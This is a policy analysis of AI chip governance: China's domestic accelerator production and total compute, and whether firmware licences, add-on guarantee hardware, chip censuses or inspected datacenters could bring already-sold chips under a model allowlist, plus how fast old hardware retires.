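The 2026 figures are forecasts for the full year. Cambricon, the best-known of Huawei's domestic rivals, would have to more than quadruple its sales to meet its target. Even Huawei's 880,000 H100e is less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

The number of chips Huawei makes nearly doubles in 2026, but their total computing power grows by only two-thirds, because the new Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100 and the older 910C to about 0.8. H100e again understates how many models the hardware can hold. Huawei's 2026 chips should have about 180 million GB of memory in total, about as much as 2.3 million H100s. A dozen of the 128 GB versions could hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits.

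Chipmakers smaller than Huawei account for a larger share of China's homemade AI chips than of those chips' computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had sold 470,000 accelerators, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. Together with five smaller companies, they had sold about 1.2 million, nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million. But their chips supply only about 204,000 H100e of a Chinese-made total of 904,000. The article's 90% range for that total is 560,000 to 1.1 million, which is wide partly because published speeds for Chinese chips vary.

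### Why fast memory is the bottleneck

An AI accelerator combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory. Most use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic. A company can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes logic dies for Huawei. US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process therefore fits only half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives SMIC's reported yield, the share of dies that work, as below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

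Yield falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the 137 mm² dies made for a Huawei phone chip are functional, which implies about 0.0026 defects per mm². At that rate, 18% of the 665 mm² dies made for the 910C would work, compared with 35% of the 400 mm² dies made for the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, giving up some computing power per chip.

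Logic dies no longer seem to be the tightest limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its capacity for them. Each 910C or 950 chip needs two of these dies.

Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million Ascend dies to Huawei's shell companies. TSMC says it complied with all regulations and has stopped supplying Sophgo.

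HBM is harder to replace. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that share would be enough for about 1.3 million chips, before assembly losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The next table shows how Epoch AI thinks Huawei will reach 1.5 million chips in 2026. The H100e figures follow from each chip's speed.

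| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative, but the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. Half of them don't use HBM, so the bottleneck doesn't affect them. The Ascend 950PR has four times as much memory as an RTX 5090 gaming card, with slightly less bandwidth. Huawei designed it mainly for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth than writing answers.

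### How quickly output could grow

Those who expect the gap to stay small point to memory and software. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Foreign HBM supports more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, so much of the new Chinese supply would only replace it. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, Huawei's output would rise to only about 11 million H100e. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible because it would cost more than $40 billion.

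Huawei's software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers describe it as unstable and poorly documented, and that Chinese developers had trained over 90% of 130 language models on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

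Weak training software on Chinese chips gives an allowlist only limited protection, because someone running an unapproved open-weight model would need the chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Poor software would make inference slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't prevent it.

The case for rapid growth rests on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will go from starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, puts China only one generation behind in HBM, with the next generation planned for 2027. Epoch AI puts China two generations behind.

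These views conflict less than they seem to, because one compares China's output with Nvidia's and the other compares it with China's own past output. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power Huawei can build with Chinese HBM grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028 but remains tiny beside Nvidia's. Epoch AI's 2028 estimate leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. Huawei's published plans don't suggest it will rely on these chips, but it could if HBM stayed scarce. Other Chinese chip designers will add to the total, although they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

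Growth after 2028 could be much larger. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but it would approach the combined computing power of all the world's datacenter accelerators at the end of 2025.

Huawei is trying to release its next chip sooner. It plans to launch two versions, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand. An earlier launch does little to raise total output while memory is short.

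### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Erich Grunewald, who studies exports of AI chips to China, forecast that the country would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The central forecast is equivalent to about 800,000 H100e, at about 2.5 H100e per B300. Grunewald expected legal imports of Nvidia's H200 to supply about 60% of the total and Chinese-made Ascends about 25%. He expected the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad through proxies.

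An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so 60% would have been about 480,000 H200s. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing let few of the chips in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August and said that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

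Nvidia then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 but had no plans for more. At roughly $26,000 each, that would be about 90,000 H200s, less than a fifth of what Grunewald expected. The estimate fits with reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

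Nvidia gave no reason for stopping H200 sales to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, who says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

Ascend production was much higher than Grunewald expected. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e equals about 350,000 B300s, while 25% of the forecast was only 80,000. Grunewald expected a shortage of HBM to hold Huawei back, but the 950PR doesn't use HBM. The forecast also counted Ascends made abroad separately, which may explain part of the difference. Adding the 90,000 H200s brings the total to nearly 390,000 B300-equivalents, excluding any smuggled chips. That is well inside Grunewald's interval, but Ascends make up about 90% of the total.

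Beijing could still change China's mix of AI chips by letting in the ones in Hong Kong, which have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

### How much computing power China has in total

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes the 904,000 from Chinese-made chips, about 460,000 from legal imports, about 450,000 from smuggled chips and just over 1 million that Chinese companies rent in datacenters abroad. The count largely reflects chips sold by the end of 2025.

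Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is just over 5% of the world's total, or a little over 1 million H100e. This is less than half of ChinaTalk's total, mainly because it leaves out rented and smuggled chips. Without those, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.4 million H100e, of which about 160,000 come from T-Head, Kunlunxin, Hygon and other makers that Epoch AI doesn't track. The remaining difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

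The estimate for rented chips is the weakest part of ChinaTalk's total. It comes from a simulation that assigns ranges to known projects, such as a large cluster in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The estimate's 90% range is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. New US rules from November 2026 bar advanced American chips from foreign datacenters that serve Chinese customers remotely, so the number of rented chips may fall.

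A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from demand, estimating that Chinese companies need at least 558,000 H100e to train their models and serve their users. Assuming that the whole stock of chips is in use only 20% of the time raises this to 2.8 million, the same as the first estimate. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% figure rests partly on conversations with people in the field, and assuming 40% instead would give 1.4 million.

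A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed out that a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million without rented chips.

American companies designed the chips behind about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's total. A rule on Nvidia's and AMD's future products could therefore affect much of the computing power China uses, but it would not cover the Chinese-made third.

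### Why an American allowlist can't reach these chips

Nvidia could build an allowlist into the firmware of its next chips and refuse to sell any without it. It has no control over Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei designs them and writes their software. The US government also has little left to threaten Huawei with, because it already restricts the company's access to advanced chips, HBM and chipmaking tools.

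China could impose its own allowlist. A few companies make nearly all of its accelerators, and Beijing has shown with the H200 that it can control which chips its technology companies buy. But Beijing would then choose the approved models. The strongest open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, are Chinese, so its list might well approve models that an American one would block. A joint scheme would need an agreed list and a way for each country to check the other's chips. It is unclear whether Huawei's Ascend chips can sign a report that an outside party could verify.

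Restricting American chips could also increase demand for Chinese ones. The US blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, and Cambricon's revenue rose more than fivefold that year. Four new large buyers entered its top five customers. Epoch AI thinks the H20 ban probably sped up the shift to Chinese chips. If Nvidia's chips ran only approved models, buyers who wanted to run others would have a similar reason to switch.

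For now, the memory shortage limits how far buyers could switch to Chinese chips. Cambricon's average price rose 26% in 2025, and extra demand for Ascends might likewise raise prices more than output while HBM is scarce. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, buyers would have more alternatives under an allowlist introduced in 2028 than under one introduced in 2026. Replacing old Nvidia chips with restricted ones could then reduce the coverage gap from old chips but increase the gap from Chinese ones.

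### Exports to other countries

Huawei was exploring foreign markets for its AI chips, such as Malaysia and Egypt, in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). This may not lead to high-volume deliveries soon, because Huawei cannot yet meet the demand it already has. Foreign buyers also face legal risk. Blablová and Rahman report that US export controls effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI hardware anywhere in the world.

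Even a few sales could matter for inference. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system. It has only about 300 H100e of computing power, but its 49,000 GB of memory could hold 35 copies of Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits. A foreign company with one such system could offer the model to many users at once, and an agreement that covered only chips inside China would not bind that company.

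## Can chips already sold be brought under an allowlist?

Governments could probably bring most datacenter chips under an allowlist after their sale, but hardly any gaming cards. A firmware update is the cheapest method, though it binds only the owners who install it. The alternatives are to attach extra hardware, to register chips and recall some, or to gather them in datacenters that inspectors can visit. All three require finding the chips first, which is feasible for those held by the few companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, but not for 200 million desktop graphics cards.

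For an allowlist, the argument for covering old chips is stronger than the argument for leaving them out, because a server full of old chips can run an unapproved model equally well however many restricted chips there are elsewhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covers existing chips because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Gomes argues that regulators only need to govern new chips, because the ungoverned share of computing power then shrinks by itself. The Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way when it phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over several years.

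### A firmware update

The licensing scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* shows how an update could restrict a chip someone already owns. A regulator would send the owner a licence, a small signed file that allows one particular chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. When the chip starts, its firmware checks for a licence with the right chip ID, a valid signature and a serial number higher than any it has used. It stores the serial number, so the owner can't use the same licence twice, and counts down the cycles. At zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

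The chip needs secure boot and a small protected memory for the serial numbers. It also needs rollback protection, which is a counter that can only go up and makes the chip reject firmware older than a certain version. Nvidia's product documents suggest that the H100 has all of these.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, examined the H100's security features in 2024. According to Ansari's summary of their report, the chip's fused keys, secure boot and attestation protect its firmware from replacement and let someone else check it remotely. The chip also has counters for operations and data traffic, and new firmware could compare their readings with a licensed limit. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat.

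Physical attacks are another weakness. In *Part II* of their series on flexHEGs, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn that a well-timed voltage disturbance can make some chips accept unsigned firmware. This takes skill and would be hard to repeat across thousands of chips, which helps if the aim is to prevent large training runs. It helps less with an allowlist, because someone who wants to run an open-weight model may need to unlock only a few chips.

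Licences alone don't restrict which models a chip runs, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that the regulator could renew a licence only after seeing evidence of how the owner used the chip under the last one. The server would keep a signed log of the software and data it loaded, and an auditor could search the log for weights that aren't on the list, so the chip wouldn't need to recognise a model. An owner could still run a forbidden model until the licence ran out. Shorter licences would give tighter control but require more paperwork.

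A stricter update would check the weights on the chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and the ones that manage the GPU can read all of its memory. Nvidia might be able to program one to hash weights as they load, but the firmware would have to tell weights apart from other data.

Only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, so any of these updates would need Nvidia's cooperation for Nvidia's chips and Huawei's for Huawei's.

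### Why owners could refuse the update

An H100 with its original firmware will keep working, because nothing in that firmware expires. Rollback protection has no effect until the owner installs the new version and raises the counter. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on remote methods while nobody knows where the chips are. An owner can also disconnect a server from the internet and keep running any model stored on it.

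A government could order owners to install the update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that a government without the legal power to do so could make the update a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, and that the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Nvidia could also withhold technical support and new software from owners who refused. Cloud customers could require the update in their contracts, or a regulator could forbid cloud companies from renting out chips that lack it. Owners of chips that can attest could then prove that they had installed it.

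Rewards might also work. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed that the US Commerce Department promise to exempt exported chips with certain security features from new restrictions. This would mainly encourage chipmakers to develop the features, but a similar promise could encourage foreign owners to update chips they already have.

These measures work best on companies with a lot to lose. A cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation can hardly refuse. Someone with a smuggled server has no warranty or export status to lose, and can keep running the same models on the old driver. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore treats firmware restrictions as a supplement to export controls, one that would reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

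### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict what people do with its gaming cards before. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards. The driver looked for signs of Ethereum mining, and the driver, firmware and chip checked one another so that owners couldn't just replace one of them. A few months later, Nvidia began selling new versions of several other cards with the same limit, but it did not slow down cards people already owned. Miners eventually got around the limiter and regained the full speed.

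Nvidia had advantages that a regulator would lack. It controlled the chip, firmware and driver, it only had to detect one well-known calculation, and it avoided the hardest part of a retrofit by applying the limit only to new cards. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues that licensing would be simpler than the mining limiter because the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. That is true of a licence that covers all use of a chip, but an allowlist that inspects weights would have to make such distinctions for a great many models.

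Licensing would also be awkward for gaming cards. They can't attest, so Nvidia would have no reliable way to confirm who had installed the update. A regulator would have to issue and renew licences for millions of households, most of which use their cards only for games.

### Adding a guarantee processor or an enclosure

Petrie and Aarne also consider how technicians could retrofit existing servers with the two parts of a flexHEG: the processor that checks the AI chip (the "guarantee processor") and the enclosure.

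The guarantee processor could plug into a spare expansion slot and read the AI chip's memory directly. But the data would pass through other components on the way, and a skilled owner might alter those components to send the processor false readings. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which lets its chips attest, also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory this way, so Nvidia might have to change that mode. Another option is to replace the server's management module, which controls functions such as power. Many servers use a standard module that is easy to swap, but it sits away from the main flow of data, so it might also receive false readings.

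Petrie and Aarne consider the network card more promising. It carries the traffic between servers, so a replacement card could inspect or block that traffic. This works well for rules on large training runs, which use many servers, but less well for an allowlist. A server with eight H100s has enough memory for Amazon's Ergo at 4 bits and can load the weights from its own disk. To enforce an allowlist, the network card would have to check the GPUs' memory as well.

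An added processor can treat the AI chip as a sealed box, so it might also work on chips that can't attest. That makes it one of the few options for the roughly one million Ampere GPUs, and for Huawei's Ascends if China agreed. It would be expensive for large cloud companies, many of which have designed their own network cards and would have to replace them.

The enclosure is harder to add than the processor. It has to keep tools out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. An enclosure around a whole rack of servers would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but technicians would have to open it to repair a failed chip. Petrie and Aarne think the best existing enclosures are very difficult to break into, though states could probably do it.

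The enclosure must be stronger if no one will inspect it. An earlier CNAS report (2024) suggested that tamper-evident seals might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Without visits, the enclosure would have to disable the chip by itself. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would send a destructive surge through the chip if someone broke in. Technicians could add them without changing the chip's design.

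Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. At 5% of an average price of about $28,000, adding the hardware to all 5.9 million Hoppers would cost roughly $8 billion. That figure is a target for designers, not an estimate of the real cost, because no finished product exists. One early prototype measures a chip's power use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a fairly optimistic assessment of datacenters, arguing that countries could check compliance there within a few years by installing dedicated hardware and building a datacenter that both sides trust.

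None of this would suit a gaming PC, because the owner would have to let someone fit the device and could later move the card to another computer.

### A census, then recall

To install hardware or check updates, a regulator needs to know where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registers. Owners of registered chips would then face random inspections to confirm that they still had the chips and weren't using them in an undeclared cluster. After the census, Aarne and Petrie hope manufacturers could recall some of the chips and fit them with flexHEGs.

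The census is expected to find nearly all datacenter chips, because a few multinational companies own most of them and keep them in a limited number of large buildings. Export rules already require these companies to keep records. The many smaller owners would be harder to find.

A complete census is unlikely. Aarne and Petrie note that a government could hide a datacenter or press companies to falsify their records. They still think the uncounted computing power could become comparable to other minor sources, such as gaming cards. They would also register fairly weak datacenter chips, because keeping the register costs little and would make it easier to add restrictions later.

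Inspections would be much better at detecting large diversions than small ones. If inspectors check a random fraction *p* of registered chips and *n* chips have gone missing, the chance that they notice is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors check 1% of the chips, they have about a 99% chance of detecting that an owner has secretly moved 500. The chance falls to about 17% if the owner has moved only 18 H100s, enough to hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits. Repeated inspections would raise these chances, but a register that could reliably prevent secret training runs might still miss the smaller number of chips needed for inference.

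Recall makes the most sense for chips that a regulator can find but can't update. Ampere chips are the clearest case in datacenters because they are old, they can't attest, and companies own most of them. A government could offer to buy them instead of paying to refit them.

Aarne and Petrie think recalling the gaming cards already in use would probably be impractical. They also argue that restricting new cards would achieve little, because people intent on misuse could use the old ones. They would rely on the police and intelligence agencies to deal with such people.

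Collecting the most capable gaming cards through a buy-back would be harder than paying for them. At $2,500 each, all 1.1 million RTX 5090s would cost less than $3 billion. But a voluntary scheme would mostly attract people who didn't mind giving up their cards, and anyone who wanted to run an unapproved model could keep theirs. People who sold their cards could also use the money to buy another unrestricted one, unless shops had stopped selling them. A compulsory scheme would need a list of owners, which nobody has.

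### Gathering chips in inspected datacenters

Inspectors can enforce an allowlist even on chips with no security features if they control which files enter a datacenter and which software its servers run, because they can then compare every model with the approved list. Petrie and Aarne similarly describe an entire datacenter as an extreme form of secure enclosure.

MIRI's draft treaty would gather chips in this way. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. An international technical body would coordinate the moves and oversee any later sale or destruction of the chips. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors couldn't verify what its chips were doing.

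Governments would look for undeclared clusters using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity data and whistleblower tips. Either country could also demand an inspection at short notice. Much of the hardware might not have to move, because the largest companies already keep their chips in big datacenters that inspectors could visit. Gathering the smaller clusters of universities and startups would be more disruptive. MIRI compares a cluster at the 16-chip threshold to that of a well-funded university lab and estimates that it would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

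The draft treaty aims to prevent anyone from training superhuman AI, and it would let people keep using existing models. It includes a list of approved training methods, which applies only to runs above 10²² operations, but no allowlist for models. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 5,000 times fewer than that threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. Members could still add a model allowlist to the inspections, and it would cover Chinese chips as well as American ones.

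A cluster exceeds the threshold if it has more computing power than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 GB. The table shows how much hardware someone could keep together without reaching either limit. The last two rows assume that regulators would count memory shared with the CPU.

| Hardware | Most that could stay outside | Total memory (GB) | Limit reached first |
|---|---|---|---|
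| H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 1,280 | Both |
| A100 (80 GB) | 16 | 1,280 | Memory |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 37 | 1,184 | Computing power |
| DGX Spark (128 GB) | 10 | 1,280 | Memory |
| Mac Studio (256 GB) | 5 | 1,280 | Memory |

Each of these groups could hold Ergo at 4 bits, but not Kimi K3, which needs 1,400 GB at that precision. A 3-bit version of Kimi K3 would take about 1,050 GB and fit in all of them, with some loss of quality. The memory limit therefore comes close to excluding the largest open-weight models. This is a coincidence, because Scher and colleagues chose the limit to prevent secret training spread across several small clusters.

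The treaty would also leave out nearly all household hardware. MIRI set the threshold partly to exclude it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. An organisation could also keep several small clusters in separate places. Slow connections between them would make training harder, but each cluster could run its own copy of a model.

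The threshold might not stay adequate for long, even for training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same level of control, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. In a little over three years, it would fall to the computing power of a single RTX 5090. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

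## How long would hardware replacement take to close the gap?

If an allowlist applied only to new chips, the gap would close as the old ones went out of use. In datacenters, old chips would supply only about 6% of the computing power after three years if sales kept growing as they have since 2024, though nearly all of those chips would still work. Half of them would probably be out of use after about seven years and 90% after about ten. Gaming cards, PCs and phones would go out of use somewhat sooner. The result for datacenters depends most on when the rule starts, because at recent growth rates each year of delay makes the uncovered stock about 2.5 times as large.

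### Why the share falls faster than the amount

Gomes's case for governing only new chips relies on the uncovered share of computing power. The amount of uncovered hardware follows a different rule:

uncovered stock after *t* years = uncovered stock at the start × share still working

Sales of new chips don't appear in this formula. However many restricted chips companies buy, the old ones keep working until they fail or their owners scrap them. New sales change only the old chips' share of the total. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and if nobody retires any chips:

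old chips' share after *t* years = *g*^(−*t*)

If *g* is 2.5, Epoch AI's estimate of recent yearly growth, the old share falls to 40% after one year, 6% after three and 1% after five. If the rule had started in early December 2026, when the world had about 50 million H100e, the total three years later would be about 780 million H100e, including the original 50 million of unrestricted chips.

Chips do retire, of course. The next table assumes that every chip works for exactly six years and compares fast-growing sales with flat ones.

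| Years after the rule starts | Growing sales: old chips still working | Growing sales: old chips' share of computing power | Flat sales: old chips still working, and their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 40% | 83% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With flat sales, the total number of chips stays constant, so the number of old chips and their share fall together. The old chips also disappear sooner than they would with growing sales, because many are already several years old when the rule starts. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an investor's analysis, Zeoli (2026) calculates that 33% of the chips in a steady fleet with six-year lives are two years old or younger. That figure rises to 61% if the fleet grows by 50% a year and 84% if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Fast growth therefore makes the old chips' share fall faster but leaves a younger stock that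 takes longer to wear out.

Old chips' share of total computing power matters for competition in training, since a developer with only old chips would fall behind those with new ones. For running open-weight models, the amount of computing power in old chips matters more than their share.

### Can sales keep growing this fast?

Growth of 2.5 times a year is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI reports some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips.

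Money is the clearest limit on growth in chip sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that yearly spending on AI chips and datacenters will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. A dollar has bought about 30% more computing power each year, so for the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.9. At that rate, spending would reach $3.7 trillion in 2028 and nearly $14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world output.

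The largest AI computers show the same relationship between growth and cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that each year the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5, their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 and their power needs doubled. If those trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Companies might avoid the power limit by splitting work among several sites, but would still have to pay for the chips.

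The biggest buyers can no longer easily fund such growth from their own earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI also found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025.

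Growth of about twofold a year looks easier to sustain for a while. If spending keeps rising by 70% a year and computing power per dollar by 30%, sales of computing power will grow about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia imply a rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to roughly 100 million in 2028, which is 2.1-fold a year. At twofold growth, the old chips' share would be about 13% after three years and 3% after five. Slower growth would therefore delay the fall in their share by about a year, but it wouldn't change how long the old chips last.

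### What a delay would add

Chipmakers would first have to develop a chip that enforces an allowlist. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years, mainly to make the security hardware resistant to tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take four more years to become widespread enough. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests that basic firmware versions could be ready within months, though without strong security. The paper also shortens the estimates for the more secure versions by about a year, but with little confidence.

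The four years for deployment overlap with the model's replacement process, so adding the two would count the same years twice. Four years after the first restricted chips shipped, they would supply about 97% of computing power if sales grew 2.5-fold a year, but 67% if sales were flat and chips lasted six years. Whether four years is enough depends on sales growth and on whether "widespread" refers to restricted chips' share of computing power or to the number of old chips left.

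Development time adds to the gap because companies keep buying unrestricted chips in the meantime. If the uncovered stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about 6-fold in two years, from 50 million to 310 million H100e. In four years it would increase about 39-fold, to nearly 2 billion, although the cost of four more years at that rate makes this unlikely. If the stock doubles each year, it would increase 4-fold in two years and 16-fold in four.

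If chipmakers kept selling about 30 million H100e a year, as in 2026, the stock would keep growing during the wait, reaching 110 million H100e after two years and 170 million after four, before subtracting retired hardware.

When the rule starts, some chips will also have left the factory but not yet started running in a datacenter. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A rule for newly made chips would miss those in warehouses and half-built datacenters, so counting only the chips running on the start date would understate the gap.

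Chipmakers could shorten the wait by installing the necessary hardware before governments agree on a list. CNAS notes that security features could ship in chips and remain unused until a government needed them. The start date in the stock model would then be the day chips began to ship with a lock that could be activated later. The lock would have to work against an owner who didn't want it activated, which is harder than including a few unused circuits.

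Another risk of a long wait is that such a rule may stop being possible. Ansari argues that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop and deploy the controls.

### How long datacenter chips keep working

Investors have argued about how long AI chips last, mainly as an accounting question. Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over its expected useful life. A longer expected life means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit.

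*GPU Useful Life*, a compilation from company filings, shows that Microsoft raised the life it assumes for servers from four years to six in 2022. Meta raised its assumption several times, reaching 5.5 years in 2025. Amazon cut its own from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

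These figures don't show when a chip stops working. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs. A chip with a value of zero in its owner's accounts could still run an unapproved model.

Estimates that AI chips have a very short life often rest on economic obsolescence or weak evidence. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years because technology advances so quickly. Tom's Hardware reported the same range from an unnamed Google architect, who blamed heavy use. As support, Tom's Hardware cited Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, GPU faults interrupted the training 148 times and memory faults another 72 times, which together equal about 9 interruptions per 100 chips a year.

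But an interruption doesn't usually mean a chip has permanently failed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research computer with 1,168 GPUs. Operators could clear many serious errors by resetting the GPU or restarting the server.

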